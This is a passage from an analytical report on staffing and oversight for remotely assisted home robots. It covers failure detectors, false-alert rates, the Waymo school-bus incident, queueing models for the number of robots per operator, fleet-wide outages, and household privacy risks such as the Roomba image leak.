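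In simulation with the policy π0.5, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts. On a physical arm putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, its best version caught 8 of 11 failures and wrongly flagged 13% of successes. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, in which the supervisor stopped each failing attempt within about two seconds, leaving the detector little to learn from. A home service would have the same problem, because its operators should also stop failing robots quickly. MIND's written explanations were right for only 3 of the 8 stove failures that the team could score, so an operator should look at the picture before trusting the explanation.

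Timing limits all these detectors. On the stove task, MIND's alarms came a median of two seconds before the supervisor stopped the arm. That much warning would help someone already watching but not an operator who has to be called, so the robot must pause as soon as the alarm goes off.

Newer detectors are designed to warn earlier. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the movements that the policy commands, and raises alarms before a failure is visible. *ReAP* (2026) estimates the risk of the actions a policy proposes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) instead measures whether the task is progressing, using a general model that needs no adjustment for each new chore. This would suit a home, where nobody can calibrate a detector for every task. Early alarms are not enough by themselves, though. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that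 a detector can achieve an excellent detection time by flagging every attempt immediately, which would make it useless.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions and 10 of them fail. A detector that catches 90% of failures finds 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 successful actions, it adds about 50 false alerts. The operator then receives about 59 alerts. About five in six are false, despite the detector's fairly low error rates, because successful actions greatly outnumber failures.

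Moving the threshold to reduce false alerts increases missed failures, and vice versa. The table shows the effect for this detector, assuming its scores for good and failed actions follow two bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity d′, a measure also used for human observers, stays at about 2.9 at every threshold.

| Good actions wrongly flagged | Failures caught, out of 10 | False alerts | Total alerts | Failures missed |
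|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8 | 198 | 208 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 50 | 59 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 7.3 | 10 | 17 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 1 | 5 | 5.7 |

Catching the last few failures produces many false alerts. Going from 1% to 5% adds about 23 false alerts for each extra failure caught, and going from 5% to 20% adds about 182. If an operator spends 20 seconds on each alert, an extra catch takes less than eight minutes in the first case and about an hour in the second. An hour is worth spending if the failure is a knife slipping near someone's hand, but not if it is a badly folded towel. The robot should therefore use a different threshold for each kind of action instead of one for the whole visit.

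The figures for MIND show how much a real robot may differ from the example. If each attempt counts as one action and 10 in 1,000 fail, its simulation results would give about 40 alerts, one in four of them for an actual failure. Its results on the stove task would give about 136 alerts, only 7 of them for actual failures. The stove figures come from very few attempts, so the true rates could be much better or worse.

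When a robot fails less often, a larger share of its alerts are false. If only one action in 1,000 fails and the detector stays the same, the operator gets about 51 alerts per 1,000 actions, at most one of them real. An operator who has dismissed fifty false alerts in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too, which is another form of complacency. Each false alert also makes other robots wait longer for help. A company that improves its robot's policy must therefore also improve the detector, or at least reset its threshold.

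### Asking less often as the robot learns

Each time an operator takes over, the recording provides training data for a situation the policy could not handle. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this idea. Its failure detector, FLOAT, measures how far the robot's attempt so far is from the closest human demonstration of the same task. When the distance becomes too large, the robot requests an operator. It can also return to an earlier position while a person puts the objects back, so the operator doesn't have to recover a mug that has already tipped over.

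The team tested the system on four laboratory tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. After two rounds of fine-tuning on the recordings, ARMADA's human intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier method that needs someone to watch full-time.

The comparison slightly favors ARMADA. Its intervention rate in the first round was higher than that of Sirius, because returning to an earlier position requires human help, so the rate had more room to drop. The team also lined up the robot and the objects the same way for every trial within a round, which won't happen in a family's home. Some failures persisted after training. For example, the robot kept misjudging which way a mug was turned, and Yu and colleagues concluded that further corrections could not completely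 solve this perception problem.

FLOAT's reported accuracy over the four tasks was nearly 95%. This is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it left alone. In a separate comparison, it scored 94.5% on the marbles but only 80% on the mug. Even perfect scores on the other two tasks would leave that average below 94%, so the overall figure probably comes from different runs. FLOAT sometimes raised a false alarm when the robot was slow to grasp the mug, and sometimes noticed an early failure late. It can only monitor tasks that someone has demonstrated.

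### The missing person on the floor

Some of the best results with few operators depend on a helper in the room. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots in a laboratory. A teleoperator sat at a virtual-reality station and took over whichever robot needed help. A floor operator walked among the robots, watched them work, and pressed a key on a portable keyboard when one was about to fail. The system then sent that robot's camera feed to the teleoperator's headset. The floor operator also put the objects back after each attempt.

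This division makes sense because the two jobs need different skills. A good teleoperator may need weeks or months of training for precise work such as inserting test tubes, and would waste that training by walking around picking up dropped tubes. The floor operator sees so many attempts that they learn when the policy tends to fail. Each key press also labels the image at that moment as an example of a robot that needs help. Software learns to predict takeovers from these images and from images of normal operation, which are labeled as not needing help. After training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts on four tasks.

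A ratio of two people to twelve robots doesn't carry over to homes, because a private home has no floor operator. Twelve robots in one laboratory can share a helper, but in twelve homes they would need twelve helpers, and hiring cleaners would make as much sense. Tau requires an adult to stay home who can stop the visit, but that adult is an untrained customer and may be working in another room. A home service therefore loses the person who catches what the detector misses, and there may be nobody to pick up the mug. It also loses a source of examples for training the detector.

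A company could keep some of the benefit by employing floor operators in a test home and using their key presses to train the detector for customers' robots. The detector would still have to work in kitchens that those operators never saw.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A robot that asks for help at the right moment still needs a correct answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the clearest example, which comes from driverless cars.

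At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed in the lane next to the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

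The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the other vehicles prompted the car to ask. The NTSB page gives the order of events but doesn't explain why the car asked or why the agent answered as they did. The investigation may take a while to settle this. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected a final report with non-binding recommendations 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened.

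Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 because a software fault could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then keep going, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo had already updated the software in November, but Austin's schools counted five more incidents later that month. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

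On January 12, though, the car acted correctly at first. It stopped, stayed stopped while people drove past, and sent a relevant question. It broke the law only after a person told it there was no reason to wait.

According to Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies that answered his questions had given assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo made a weaker promise, that its system "can also reject" suggestions if it deems that appropriate. The senator's office is right that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances, and the reason applies to any robot that asks for help.

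A car can reject bad advice only about things it can judge for itself. It can refuse an agent's instruction to drive on if its sensors show a child in front of the bumper. But the car in Austin presumably asked about the bus's signals because it was unsure of them, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. A robot's own checks are weakest on the questions it sends to a person. KnowNo has the same gap, since its guarantee assumes that the person who helps always answers correctly. If a robot asks for help in 67% of trials and the operator gets 5% of the answers wrong, its success rate falls by up to 3.4 percentage points.

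### Asking better questions at home

The Austin question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "no" could apply to either. A home robot that asks "Is this pan empty and cool?" has the same problem, because "no" could mean a pan of cold soup or a hot, empty pan. The robot should ask about one fact at a time and offer answers that name what the operator sees, such as "oil", "water", "empty" and "can't tell". "Can't tell" matters most, because an operator with a blurred picture and only two buttons has to guess, and one of those buttons lets the robot proceed.

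When the robot asks a question, it should also say what it will do with the answer. A message such as "If you answer 'empty', I will turn the pan over" gives the operator a reason to look again. If the operator doesn't answer, or answers "can't tell", the robot should leave the pan where it is.

Nobody has published what the Austin agent saw. In a home, the operator should get a sharp close-up of the object, a wider view of the room, the age of each image and a few seconds of video from before the question. For a question about medicine, the operator should see both labels in full beside the resident's current prescription. If the robot shows its own guess, it should do so only after the operator has answered, because people tend to go along with a machine that is usually right. Other people's behaviour is also weak evidence. Five human drivers passed the bus in Austin, and a resident who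 walks calmly past a puddle may not have seen it.

The amount of confirmation a robot needs should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. One person's word is enough to make a robot wait, because an unnecessary wait does little harm. An irreversible action, such as handing over pills or emptying a pan of oil, should need a second check by another operator or the resident. If one person wrongly approves such an action once in 50 times, two people judging independently would both do so once in 2,500. Their judgments are independent only if they have separate evidence, though, and two operators looking at the same blurred label are likely to make the same mistake. A resident who can pick up the box and read it is a better second check than another person looking through the same camera.

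The robot can also check the operator's answer against its own best estimate. If the two conflict, it should point this out and ask again before it moves. In Austin, that might have led to a second question with a close-up of the extended stop arms.

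## Setting the number of robots per operator

Even a robot that asks a clear question at the right moment may have to wait if the operator is busy with another home. Assigning more robots to each operator lowers the cost of each visit but makes the robots wait longer. The best-known formula for calculating how many robots one person can handle tends to give too high a number.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the estimated number of robots one operator can handle at once. Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003 and later worked with Crandall on a definition based on neglect time and interaction time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes neglect time as how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time as how long the operator needs to deal with the robot.

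fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

The formula comes from one robot's cycle, in which the robot works alone for the neglect time and then occupies the operator for the interaction time. If a robot folds laundry for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, its cycle lasts 33 minutes. The operator can fit 11 three-minute interactions into a cycle, so the fan-out is 11.

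The neglect time depends on what the company considers acceptable. It may well be 30 minutes if the company cares only about finished laundry. But an operator who is expected to notice a child walking up to the robot's arm can't look away for even three seconds, so the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is close to one. A higher fan-out therefore makes sense only for remote assistance in which the robot can wait safely for an answer.

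### Measured values

Olsen and Wood had people assign goals to simulated robots in a search task. Fan-out levelled off at about eight robots, according to Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014) in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*. Olsen and Wood suspected that this number depends heavily on the task.

*Plan or not* (2014), a study of a single robot, reported much lower values. Its 19 student volunteers each worked with a simulated humanoid searching an office building for casualties. They saw only the robot's camera feed, and they solved puzzles when they had time. One version of the robot planned the search itself and acted on its own choice if the person did not respond within ten seconds. The other listed its possible actions and waited. Fan-out was 2.30 with planning and 1.66 without.

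Fan-out is 1 divided by the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, so these values mean the robot took up about 43% of a person's time with planning and 60% without. Nobody in the study supervised two robots, so it doesn't show that anyone could. The volunteers also stepped in more often as the 20-minute limit approached, so a neglect time measured during a calm period may be too long for a rushed one.

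One person can direct far more robots if a single command applies to many of them. In a 2021 military field experiment, Taranta and colleagues had one user control 174 air and ground vehicles by giving orders to the whole swarm. But that user had support from a commander, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' health, and field staff who recovered them. This method helps little in private homes, because the same command rarely suits different kitchens.

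### Why 11 robots are too many

The fan-out formula counts the operator's total work correctly but leaves out the time robots spend waiting for help. It describes a case where robots need help one at a time, each just as the operator finishes with the last. In practice, robots get stuck at random, so sometimes none need help and sometimes three need it at once.

The machine-repair queue, a standard engineering model for this problem, describes one mechanic looking after several machines that break down at random. Suppose one operator has five robots. Each robot works for an average of 30 minutes between requests, and each request takes an average of three minutes to handle. Both times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short, a few are long, and the time already elapsed doesn't help predict the time remaining.

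When one robot asks for help, its wait depends on how many of the other four already need the operator. Each further robot in need multiplies the weight of that state by the number of robots still working and by 3/30, or 0.1:

| Other robots needing help | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64.7% |
| 1 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 25.9% |
| 2 | 0.4 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.12 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 0.12 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.024 | 1.6% |
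| 4 | 0.024 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.0024 | 0.2% |

The weights add up to 1.5464, and dividing each one by that total converts it to a probability. The operator is free for 64.7% of requests, so about 35% have to wait. On average, 0.47 robots are ahead of a request, and each takes three minutes, so the mean wait over all requests is 1.4 minutes.

By the same calculation, about 73% of requests have to wait when there are ten robots, and the mean wait rises to 5.2 minutes, almost four times as long as with five robots. With the 11 robots that fan-out allows, 79% of requests wait and the mean is 6.4 minutes.

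With five robots, a third of the robots that call find the operator busy, even though the operator is busy only 44% of the time. A manager could easily mistake the idle time for spare capacity. Real requests may cluster more than they do in the model, since a cluttered flat can stop the same robot three times in ten minutes. False alerts also take up the operator's time.

### Time lost between robots

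An operator who switches from one home to another also has to work out what is happening in the new one. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell added three kinds of waiting to the fan-out calculation for drones. A drone may wait while the operator works out the situation and decides what to do, while it is in a queue behind other drones, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

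In one simulation, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing situation awareness. The predicted number still fell by 36% when the drones were so automated that the operator handled only exceptions. Home robots differ greatly from drones, but their operators also have to understand unfamiliar scenes through a camera.

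If getting oriented adds one minute to each three-minute request, fan-out falls from 11 to 8.5. If the operator also takes a minute to notice the call, it falls to 7. The extra minute of orientation has a larger effect on the queue. With five robots, lengthening requests from three to four minutes raises the mean wait from 1.4 to 2.6 minutes, and 45% of requests then have to wait.

The extra time may grow with the number of robots. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoids, cites work by Wong and Seet showing that supervising more robots increases workload and can reduce situation awareness. A company that measures interaction time with two robots per operator should measure it again before moving to five.

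### Sharing a pool of operators

Robots wait less if any free operator can answer any robot. When each operator has their own five robots, one operator may have three calls waiting while another has none. In a shared pool, the free operator takes the next waiting call. The table uses the same 30-minute and three-minute averages, with five robots per operator in every row.

| Operators | Robots | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
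|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 35% | 84 s |
| 2 | 10 | 22% | 29 s |
| 4 | 20 | 10% | 7 s |

Sharing robots among four operators cuts the mean wait by more than 90% without increasing anyone's workload, because all four are rarely busy at once.

An operator who always serves the same five homes learns where the toys usually lie and which resident is hard of hearing, while a pooled operator may be seeing a home for the first time. If that adds a minute to each request, 34% of requests have to wait when two operators share ten robots, almost as many as when each operator handles five separately. The mean wait is 1.1 minutes instead of 1.4, so most of the benefit of pooling is lost. A company could keep more of it by pooling operators in small groups that get to know the same homes, or by sending each request first to an operator who has served that home before.

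### Deciding which robot to help first

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to choose which waiting robot to help next in fleets where all the robots share one policy and learn from human help. Their software gives each robot a priority score and sends the next free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. The supervisor then stays for a minimum time to avoid switching between robots too often.

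The team's own ranking puts stuck robots first, because they can't continue until a person resets them. Robots with high uncertainty about their next movement come second. The software estimates this uncertainty by training several networks on different samples of the data and measuring how much their predictions of the next movement differ. Robots that another network predicts have a high probability of getting stuck come third. For an initial period, the ranking ignores stuck robots so that supervisors can focus on demonstrations that improve a weak policy.

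The researchers tested the ranking on 100 simulated robots with ten supervisors. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. They scored each method by return on human effort, which is roughly the number of successful tasks per unit of human time. Their ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. In a physical test, two people helped four robot arms push blocks, and the ranking did only slightly better than the alternatives. This was partly because a person may choose any of several equally good pushes, which makes the policy look uncertain even when it doesn't need help. A home robot choosing between two identical mugs might look uncertain for the same reason.

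The simulation used programs in place of human supervisors. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes perfect situation awareness, instant switching between robots and no network delay. Nguyen and colleagues make the same criticism and add that, for humanoid fleets, the physical consequences of late help must be taken into account. The simulation therefore leaves out the waits that Cummings and Mitchell found most harmful.

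A home service should rank robots by how soon someone could get hurt, and use lost working time only to break ties. The existing ranking puts stuck robots first, which makes sense in a warehouse, where an idle robot earns nothing. In a home, a robot that is working normally but holding a hot pan as a child comes into the kitchen needs attention before one that has stopped safely in an empty hallway. The service should also raise a robot's priority the longer it waits, because a low-ranked robot might otherwise never get an answer on a busy evening.

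Ranking calls by urgency changes which ones wait, but it doesn't add operators to answer them. If an urgent call can interrupt a routine one, the operator has to leave the first robot in a safe state before switching, which also takes time.

### Ratios in working services

Tau's service began with one operator per robot, which suits operators who also have to watch for people getting too close to the robot. The ratio may have changed since Tau started sending two robots on each visit.

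At the other extreme, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents do not continuously monitor any car, so this ratio applies only to remote assistance and is not evidence that one person can watch more than one robot at a time.

The figure is also approximate, because it compares agents on duty with every car Waymo owns, including any that are parked or charging. It was soon out of date as well. The fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars by August, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). If the number of agents had not changed, that would be one agent for every 57 cars, but Waymo may have hired more.

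A ratio this high is possible because the exchanges are short. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that they "typically last only seconds" (techyes, 2026). If each exchange took 20 seconds, 43 cars would keep an agent fully occupied only by each calling every 14 minutes. If requests took three minutes, the same agent could handle 43 robots only if each worked for more than two hours between calls. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so it is unknown how close Waymo's agents come to their limit.

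*Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ten robots that are still learning would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The team took the share of practice time a person spent helping one robot arm and multiplied it by ten. The arm practised by doing a task and then undoing it, and the person stepped in only when it failed to reset the scene. When the task was putting a test tube in place, the person helped for 42 seconds during nearly 23 minutes of practice.

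Qiao and colleagues caution that they never ran ten robots together, and that an average does not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they may wait. In the machine-repair queue model, for example, about a quarter of requests would arrive while the operator was busy, even at the workload behind the 30.8% estimate. Qiao and colleagues suggest staggering the robots' practice sessions to spread out the alerts, but they have not tested this.

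The estimate also applies poorly to homes. The operator in the laboratory put objects back by hand, which a remote operator can't do. When the arm failed at its main task, it could usually reset the scene and try again. By the end of training it still failed in 30% of physical trials, and a home robot that failed that often with a family's dishes would need far more help.

### When every robot asks at once

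All these calculations assume that requests are independent, meaning that one robot needing help doesn't make another more likely to need it. That assumption failed in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and the traffic lights went out.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. This created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo later paused the service and had its cars pull over.

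Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars asked for help only occasionally. Waymo did not publish the number of requests or how long the cars waited, so nobody outside the company can calculate how far demand exceeded its staff. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026. The company had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

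The consequences are clearer in the city's records. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of cars was probably lower because one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The surge also affected the telephone line for emergency services, which city dispatchers called 31 times, once waiting 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

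A surge of calls can quickly overwhelm an operator who supervises many robots. If 43 robots call one operator at the same moment and each answer takes 20 seconds, the last robot waits 14 minutes. If each answer takes three minutes, the last robot waits more than two hours. Pooling operators doesn't help, because every other operator in the pool has 43 calls too.

A faulty software update could cause such a surge among home robots by making every robot in a fleet stop at the same kind of rug. After a network outage, all the affected robots might request help as soon as the connection returned. An evening peak is milder but happens every day. If robots request help twice as often after dinner, when people and pets are moving about, then with five robots per operator, 60% of requests wait instead of 35%, and the mean wait rises from 1.4 to 3.0 minutes. A company that staffs for its daily average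 will have too few operators in the evening, when most people are near the robots.

Some stoppages also need a person on site. On July 4, 2026, stalled Waymo cars began causing trouble in San Francisco more than two hours before the evening fireworks. Several ran out of battery, tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic, and the cars stayed there for two hours, according to The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A humanoid that runs out of battery on someone's stairs needs a technician to come to the home, so a company also has to set the number of robots per field technician.

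Safety researcher Philip Koopman called the December disruption an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In a commentary for Stanford CIS, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Robots in separate homes can't block one another, so prioritizing requests is easier for a cleaning company.

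Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as its director of product management told the hearing. One message replaces thousands of answers to individual cars, but a mistake in it would reach every car. For home robots, the safest instruction to send to a whole fleet is to put down what they are holding and wait.

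A cleaning company has another advantage over a taxi service, because most chores can wait until tomorrow. It can stop robots from starting new tasks when the queue of calls to operators exceeds a set length, and schedule risky chores for when operators are free. It can also install each software update on a few robots first, so that a fault produces far fewer calls.

### A staffing rule based on the longest tolerable wait

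The longest tolerable wait is the time a robot can go without an answer before the delay could cause harm. It depends on what the robot can do while it waits. A robot that can put everything down and stand in a clear space may be able to wait half an hour. One that can only stand still holding a pan of hot oil may have a minute or less, even in an empty kitchen.

For a chosen limit, the queue model gives the share of requests that would exceed it. These figures are for one operator, with the same 30-minute and three-minute averages as before:

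| Robots | Wait over 1 minute | Wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 13% | 4% |
| 5 | 28% | 10% |
| 11 | 72% | 47% |

If a company accepts that 5% of requests will wait more than five minutes, one operator can supervise three robots. If the limit is one minute, even two robots are too many. Operators can supervise more robots each if they share them. With four operators sharing 32 robots, or eight each, about 3% of requests would wait more than five minutes.

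But that result holds only while requests are independent. If a shared fault stopped all 32 robots, the last would wait about 21 minutes. To stay within the limit even then, an operator must be able to deal with every other robot before the last one runs out of time:

robots per operator ≤ 1 + longest tolerable wait / interaction time

The maximum number of robots per operator is the longest tolerable wait divided by the interaction time, plus one. This is the fan-out formula with the wait in place of neglect time. With a five-minute limit on waiting and three-minute requests, it gives 2.7, so each operator can supervise two robots. The interaction time should include the time the operator needs to get oriented, and it should be based on slow requests during the busiest hour, because an average would leave the last robot waiting too long about half the time.

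The company should apply the rule to the riskiest chore a robot may be doing when it calls for help. If the robot can't safely wait at all, as when it is pouring hot water beside someone, the rule gives one robot per operator. If every robot can put down the laundry and wait safely for 30 minutes, the rule gives 11, the same number as fan-out. A company that wants more robots per operator should therefore first give its robots more ways to wait safely.

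## Protecting household privacy and the remote connection

Sharing operators among many homes shortens the wait for help, but it also lets more strangers see into each home. In a pool of four operators, any of them may answer a robot's call from a customer's bedroom. Engineers, and contractors who label training images, may see the recordings later. Some privacy protections, such as deleting old video, don't interfere with the operator's work, but others, such as blurring people, can hide what the operator needs to see to prevent an injury.

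### What leaves the home

A robot has to send live video out of the home whenever a remote operator steers it. If the two cameras that serve as the eyes of Tau's robot each take 30 pictures a second, they produce 216,000 pictures in an hour's visit. Any of these may show something the customer forgot to put away, such as a receipt or a bill, the examples Goldberg gave to CBS News.

NEO also has four microphones, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the operator can hear as well as see through the robot, but Robots in Life's *1X NEO*, a third-party product listing, says that 1X masks conversations from operators. Both could be right if the software removes speech but passes on other sounds. That would be a sensible compromise, since an operator could react to breaking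 glass without hearing a family argument, but the software would have to let a shout of "stop!" through.

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), a launch announcement, describes a robot that recognizes when someone is addressing it and remembers earlier conversations. Its microphones must therefore be on before anyone speaks to the robot, and the robot or the company must store some of what people said.

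Maps reveal less than pictures, and a company can keep the two separate. Amazon says that its wheeled home robot, Astro, sends map data to the company's cloud, but that the data contain no images or video.

The table separates what an operator needs during a task from what a company may want afterwards.

| Data | What the operator needs | Who else may see it | How long oversight requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
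| Video | The current picture and the last few seconds | Engineers, data labellers, police with a warrant | Seconds, or longer after an accident |
| Sound | Footsteps, breaking glass, a shout | The same people | Seconds, or longer after an accident |
| Map | The robot's position and the forbidden areas | Engineers | As long as the robot works in the home |
| Commands and movements | Whether the last command worked | Engineers, accident investigators | Until any complaint is settled |
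| Training clips | Nothing | Engineers, data labellers | Not at all |

The companies have published much less about who sees the data and how long they keep it. Asked about security, Koch told CBS News that Tau has "full control" over what it collects because the cameras, networking and computers are its own. This suggests that few outside firms handle the video, but it leaves open which employees may watch it and when Tau deletes it.

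According to *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Promises Help With Household Chores* (Jungco, 2025), 1X encrypts customer data, restricts access to it and lets users review in the app what they share. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the video on its way to the operator, but the operator still has to see it unencrypted.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated the day before pre-orders opened, covers names, payments, cookies and website visits, but not video from the robot. It sets no retention period in days or months, and it says 1X does not knowingly collect personal information from children. That is plausible for a website, but a robot with cameras in a family home will record children on its first day. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) apply this policy to anyone who pays a deposit, and the Terms of Sale appear only at purchase, so customers join the waiting list without learning what happens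 to the video.

Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Privacy Notice*, for a warehouse robot, separates performance figures from images, names the groups of staff who have access, and gives a six-month period for deleting service logs the company no longer needs. A home robot sees far more private things than a warehouse robot, so its owner should get at least this much detail.

### Keeping the live view apart from the recordings

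An operator needs live video to stop a robot's arm from hitting a child, but that purpose doesn't require keeping the video long-term. A robot could hold the last minute of video in its own memory, overwrite it continuously and save it only after a collision, an emergency stop or a complaint. This would give operators the replay that helps them take over and investigators the evidence they want after an accident.

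Training requires the opposite, because engineers want to reuse recordings for each new version of the robot's software. Keeping those recordings creates most of the long-term risk. Koch told CBS News that Tau wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. At that rate, a thief who copied the archive would get recordings of about 1,000 visits if Tau deleted them after a week, and 104,000 if it had kept everything for two years.

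1X's statements about recordings are hard to reconcile. According to TechRadar, the company promises not to save personal data from sessions in which an employee guides the robot. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X's answers to common questions, in which the company says that data from real-world tasks build NEO's basic intelligence. 1X adds that it doesn't profile customers or sell the data, and that customers can opt out. Perhaps 1X removes names and faces and treats the rest as impersonal. But a recording of someone's living room is difficult to make impersonal, because a neighbour may recognize the room from its furniture and the view from the window.

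Opting out protects a household most at the start. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer quoted in the same article, says that once a company has trained a model on sensitive data, the training is "virtually impossible to completely unwind." A company that deletes a clip on request may still be using software trained on it. McGee also warns that a subpoena, a search warrant or an intruder could expose material that the household considers private. Opting out before the company records anything also prevents this exposure.

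Børnich describes privacy as something customers can choose to give up in varying amounts for a more useful robot. "Depending on how much you want to trade, we can be more useful," he said in an interview quoted in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This is fair if customers who share less get a robot that learns their chores more slowly, but not if their operator also gets a worse live picture, which would make the robot less safe. The app should have separate switches for live viewing and training, and refusing training should not affect live viewing.

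### How pictures from test Roombas reached Facebook

The best-documented leak from a household robot began with training data. In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on 15 screenshots from test versions of the Roomba J7, iRobot's robot vacuum. One series showed a young woman sitting on a toilet. Another picture showed a boy of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor, with his face clearly visible.

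The robots had taken the pictures in 2020. iRobot sent them to Scale AI, a company whose contract workers label images so that software can learn to recognize objects. Workers in Venezuela then posted some of them in private groups on Facebook and elsewhere, where they talked about their jobs. The workers already had access to the pictures through their work, so nobody had to break into a robot or a server.

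iRobot said that these were modified development robots, which it never sold to consumers. The people who had them at home were employees or paid volunteers who had signed agreements, and each robot carried a bright green sticker announcing that it was recording. According to iRobot, it was up to participants to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's way.

After the report, iRobot said it was ending its relationship with the service provider that had leaked the images and would take measures to prevent another leak. In January 2023, Guo published interviews with testers who felt misled. They knew the robot was recording but had not understood that people in other countries would see the images. Ending one contract does not correct that misunderstanding, which could recur at any company that uses people to label home video. A consent form should therefore name the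 kinds of people who will see the recordings, including contractors.

The woman's pictures also show how easily blurring can fail in a recording. Something blocked her face in the main image, but it was visible in the smaller stills below. If software finds and blurs a face in 99% of frames, a person on screen for ten seconds at 30 frames a second will still appear unblurred in about three frames. A live operator would hardly notice them, but anyone with the recording can pause on them.

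### Testing NEO's privacy settings against oversight

1X has described four ways for owners to limit what an operator sees or does: approving sessions, setting time windows, marking no-go zones and blurring people. Each of these can also interfere with the operator's supervision of the robot.

Remote sessions always require the owner's approval, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. This rule suits a session the owner booked to fold shirts, but it works less well when a robot working autonomously runs into trouble with a full glass in its hand while its owner is in a meeting. An operator who has to wait ten minutes for permission can't help within the five-minute limit used in the staffing example. Owners should be able to approve emergency sessions in advance, on condition that the operator only makes the robot safe and then disconnects.

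An owner who approves a session from work may also not know who is at home. Jang and colleagues describe owners scheduling chores and returning to a cleaner home, but a teenager may get home before they do. The robot should announce the operator aloud and give anyone present a moment to object.

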